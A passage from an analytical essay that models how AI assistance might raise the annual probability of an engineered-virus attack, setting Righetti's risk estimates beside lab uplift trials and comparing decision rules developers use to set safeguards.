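| Able to make the virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
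| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti also assumes that some people would be caught or stopped, that one attack in five would cause an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. The two scenarios differ only in people's abilities and the rates at which they try.

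For each group, the calculation is a chain of multiplications:

people × share able × share who get through × share who try × 20%

If 67% of PhDs and 33% of the others get through, the three groups add up to 0.17% a year at baseline and 1.4% with AI. Righetti's summary table labels those percentages as the share caught or stopped, but that would give 2.4% with AI, which is further from the published result. The published figures come from simulations that draw each input from a range, so rounded inputs won't reproduce them exactly.

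The ten-point rise is only one of several changes. Making them one at a time, with the same rounded inputs, gives:

| Change, added in turn | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Graduates able to make the virus rise from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Graduates become twice as likely to try | 1.0% |
| Changes for PhDs and everyone else | 1.4% |

A trial could measure the first change but not the second, which in this calculation adds about as much risk.

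The uncertainty is very large. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave lower medians, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

Righetti estimates that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion, and suggests that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The 12,000 is the difference between two medians, 14,000 with AI and 2,000 without, and both come from heavily skewed distributions. With AI, the range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If that distribution were lognormal, with the same median and upper end, its mean would be about 80,000. A decision based on expected loss should use the mean, so 12,000 may be too low even if all of Righetti's assumptions are right.

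### Setting the Active Site result beside the model

In the Active Site laboratory trial, the share of people who completed all three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with model access (95% interval for the difference, −9.9 to +6.9). The top of that interval is below Righetti's ten points, so the trial is evidence against mid-2025 chatbots having reached that level.

The trial doesn't settle the question, though. Most participants were undergraduates, the tasks were simpler than the work Righetti describes, and newer models may help more. Some of the trial's conditions were also more favourable than an attacker's, while others were less favourable.

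A rise of less than ten percentage points can still matter. Suppose the top of the trial's interval applies to the graduates in Righetti's model, and everything else in the model stays at its baseline. Their ability then rises from 1% to 7.9%, and the annual probability rises from 0.17% to about 0.45%. The trial's result is therefore compatible with a risk more than two and a half times the baseline.

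That calculation adds the difference between the trial's arms to the 1% of graduates that Righetti assumes are capable. But 6.6% of the trial's control arm succeeded, so the baselines differ and the ratio may be the better scale. The top of the ratio's interval was 2.62, which would raise ability from 1% to 2.62% and the annual probability to only 0.24%. The best estimate favours the ratio too, because subtracting 1.4 points from 1% would give a negative percentage. The choice of scale makes almost a twofold difference to the annual probability here, even with the same assumptions about attackers' motives.

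### Four decision rules

Even with an agreed quantity, somebody has to decide how to treat uncertainty. A developer could act:

- if the effect is statistically significant
- if the best estimate exceeds a set margin
- if the upper limit of the interval exceeds that margin
- if the expected loss from doing nothing exceeds the cost of acting

Under a rule that requires statistical significance, an increase in common successes is easier to detect than an increase in rare ones. To have 80% power at the usual 5% level, a trial of model B would need about 95 people per arm and a trial of model A about 7,800. A developer could run a reasonably large trial of A, find no significant effect and release it, even if each success would kill thousands.

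The next table applies the first three rules to published results, using illustrative margins of a doubling, ten percentage points or about a tenth of the scoring scale.

| Result | Margin | Significant? | Best estimate above margin? | Upper limit above margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, written plans | 0.8 of a point | No | No | Borderline |
| OpenAI 2024, experts' accuracy | 1 point | No | No | Yes |
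| Anthropic, plans with Claude Sonnet 4 | Doubled score | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, plans with Claude Opus 4 | Doubled score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, question sets | Doubled accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active Site, cell culture | 10 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| Active Site, all core tasks | 10 points | No | No | No |
| Active Site, all core tasks | Doubled success | No | No | Yes |

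Some upper limits can be calculated from the published results. Sonnet 4's score ratio of 1.70 was not statistically significant, so its confidence interval must include 1. The interval should extend at least as far above 1.70 as below it, which puts the upper limit at 2.4 or more. RAND's upper limit comes from a rough interval calculated from its p-value.

Only two of these results would have triggered action under the significance rule. The upper-limit rule would have triggered it for nearly all of them, partly because the early trials were so small. The one exception is Active Site's main outcome, which would not have triggered action with a margin of ten points but would have with a margin of a doubling. The rows also cover very different tasks, and a ten-point increase on cell culture, which most controls could do anyway, is much less alarming than the same increase on the whole sequence.

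Developers have often used something like the upper-limit rule. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It did so for cyberattacks in 2026, when it first announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for its Astra model. By 1 September it had more evidence and believed that Astra met the threshold. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the stricter protections on Opus 4. This policy is cautious, but without a stated margin, outsiders can't tell what evidence would have been enough to rule the danger out.

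The result of Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview would have triggered a rule based on statistical significance, but it was far from the company's own absolute warning level. Amazon's rule required action only on the radiological result.

Expected loss is the only one of the four rules that takes the cost of acting into account. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model adds nothing and a 10% chance that it adds 5 percentage points. The average is 0.5 points. With two attempts a year and $10 billion of damage per success:

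expected loss = 2 × 0.005 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

A developer should then adopt a safeguard that prevents the harm for $20 million a year, but not one that costs $500 million. A rule based on the most likely effect, which is zero, would require neither safeguard. An upper-limit rule with a margin below 5 points could require either one, regardless of cost. Safeguards can be expensive to run. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models uses roughly 20% extra computing power.

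Calculating expected loss requires all the inputs that make Righetti's range so wide, and whoever chooses those inputs can determine the result. It would be better for a government or an independent body to set the figures for the number of attempts and the damage in public, before any trial, and use them to calculate a limit on uplift. The developer would then have to show that the upper end of its trial's interval was below that limit.

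Suppose the public body will accept at most an extra 0.1% chance per year of a certain catastrophe. It expects two attempts a year, and thinks that everything outside the trial's task would go right for the attacker one time in ten:

largest acceptable difference = 0.1% ÷ (2 × 10%) = 0.5 percentage points

If 5% of people succeed in both arms, a trial needs roughly 23,000 people per arm to have 80% power to rule out an increase of 0.5 percentage points, and no laboratory trial will be that large. The trial can be much smaller if the task is harder. If 600 people attempt such a task with the model and none succeed, the upper limit on their success rate is about 0.5%, and uplift can't be larger than the success rate. This limit applies to attackers only if the 600 people were as capable as the attackers and tried as hard.
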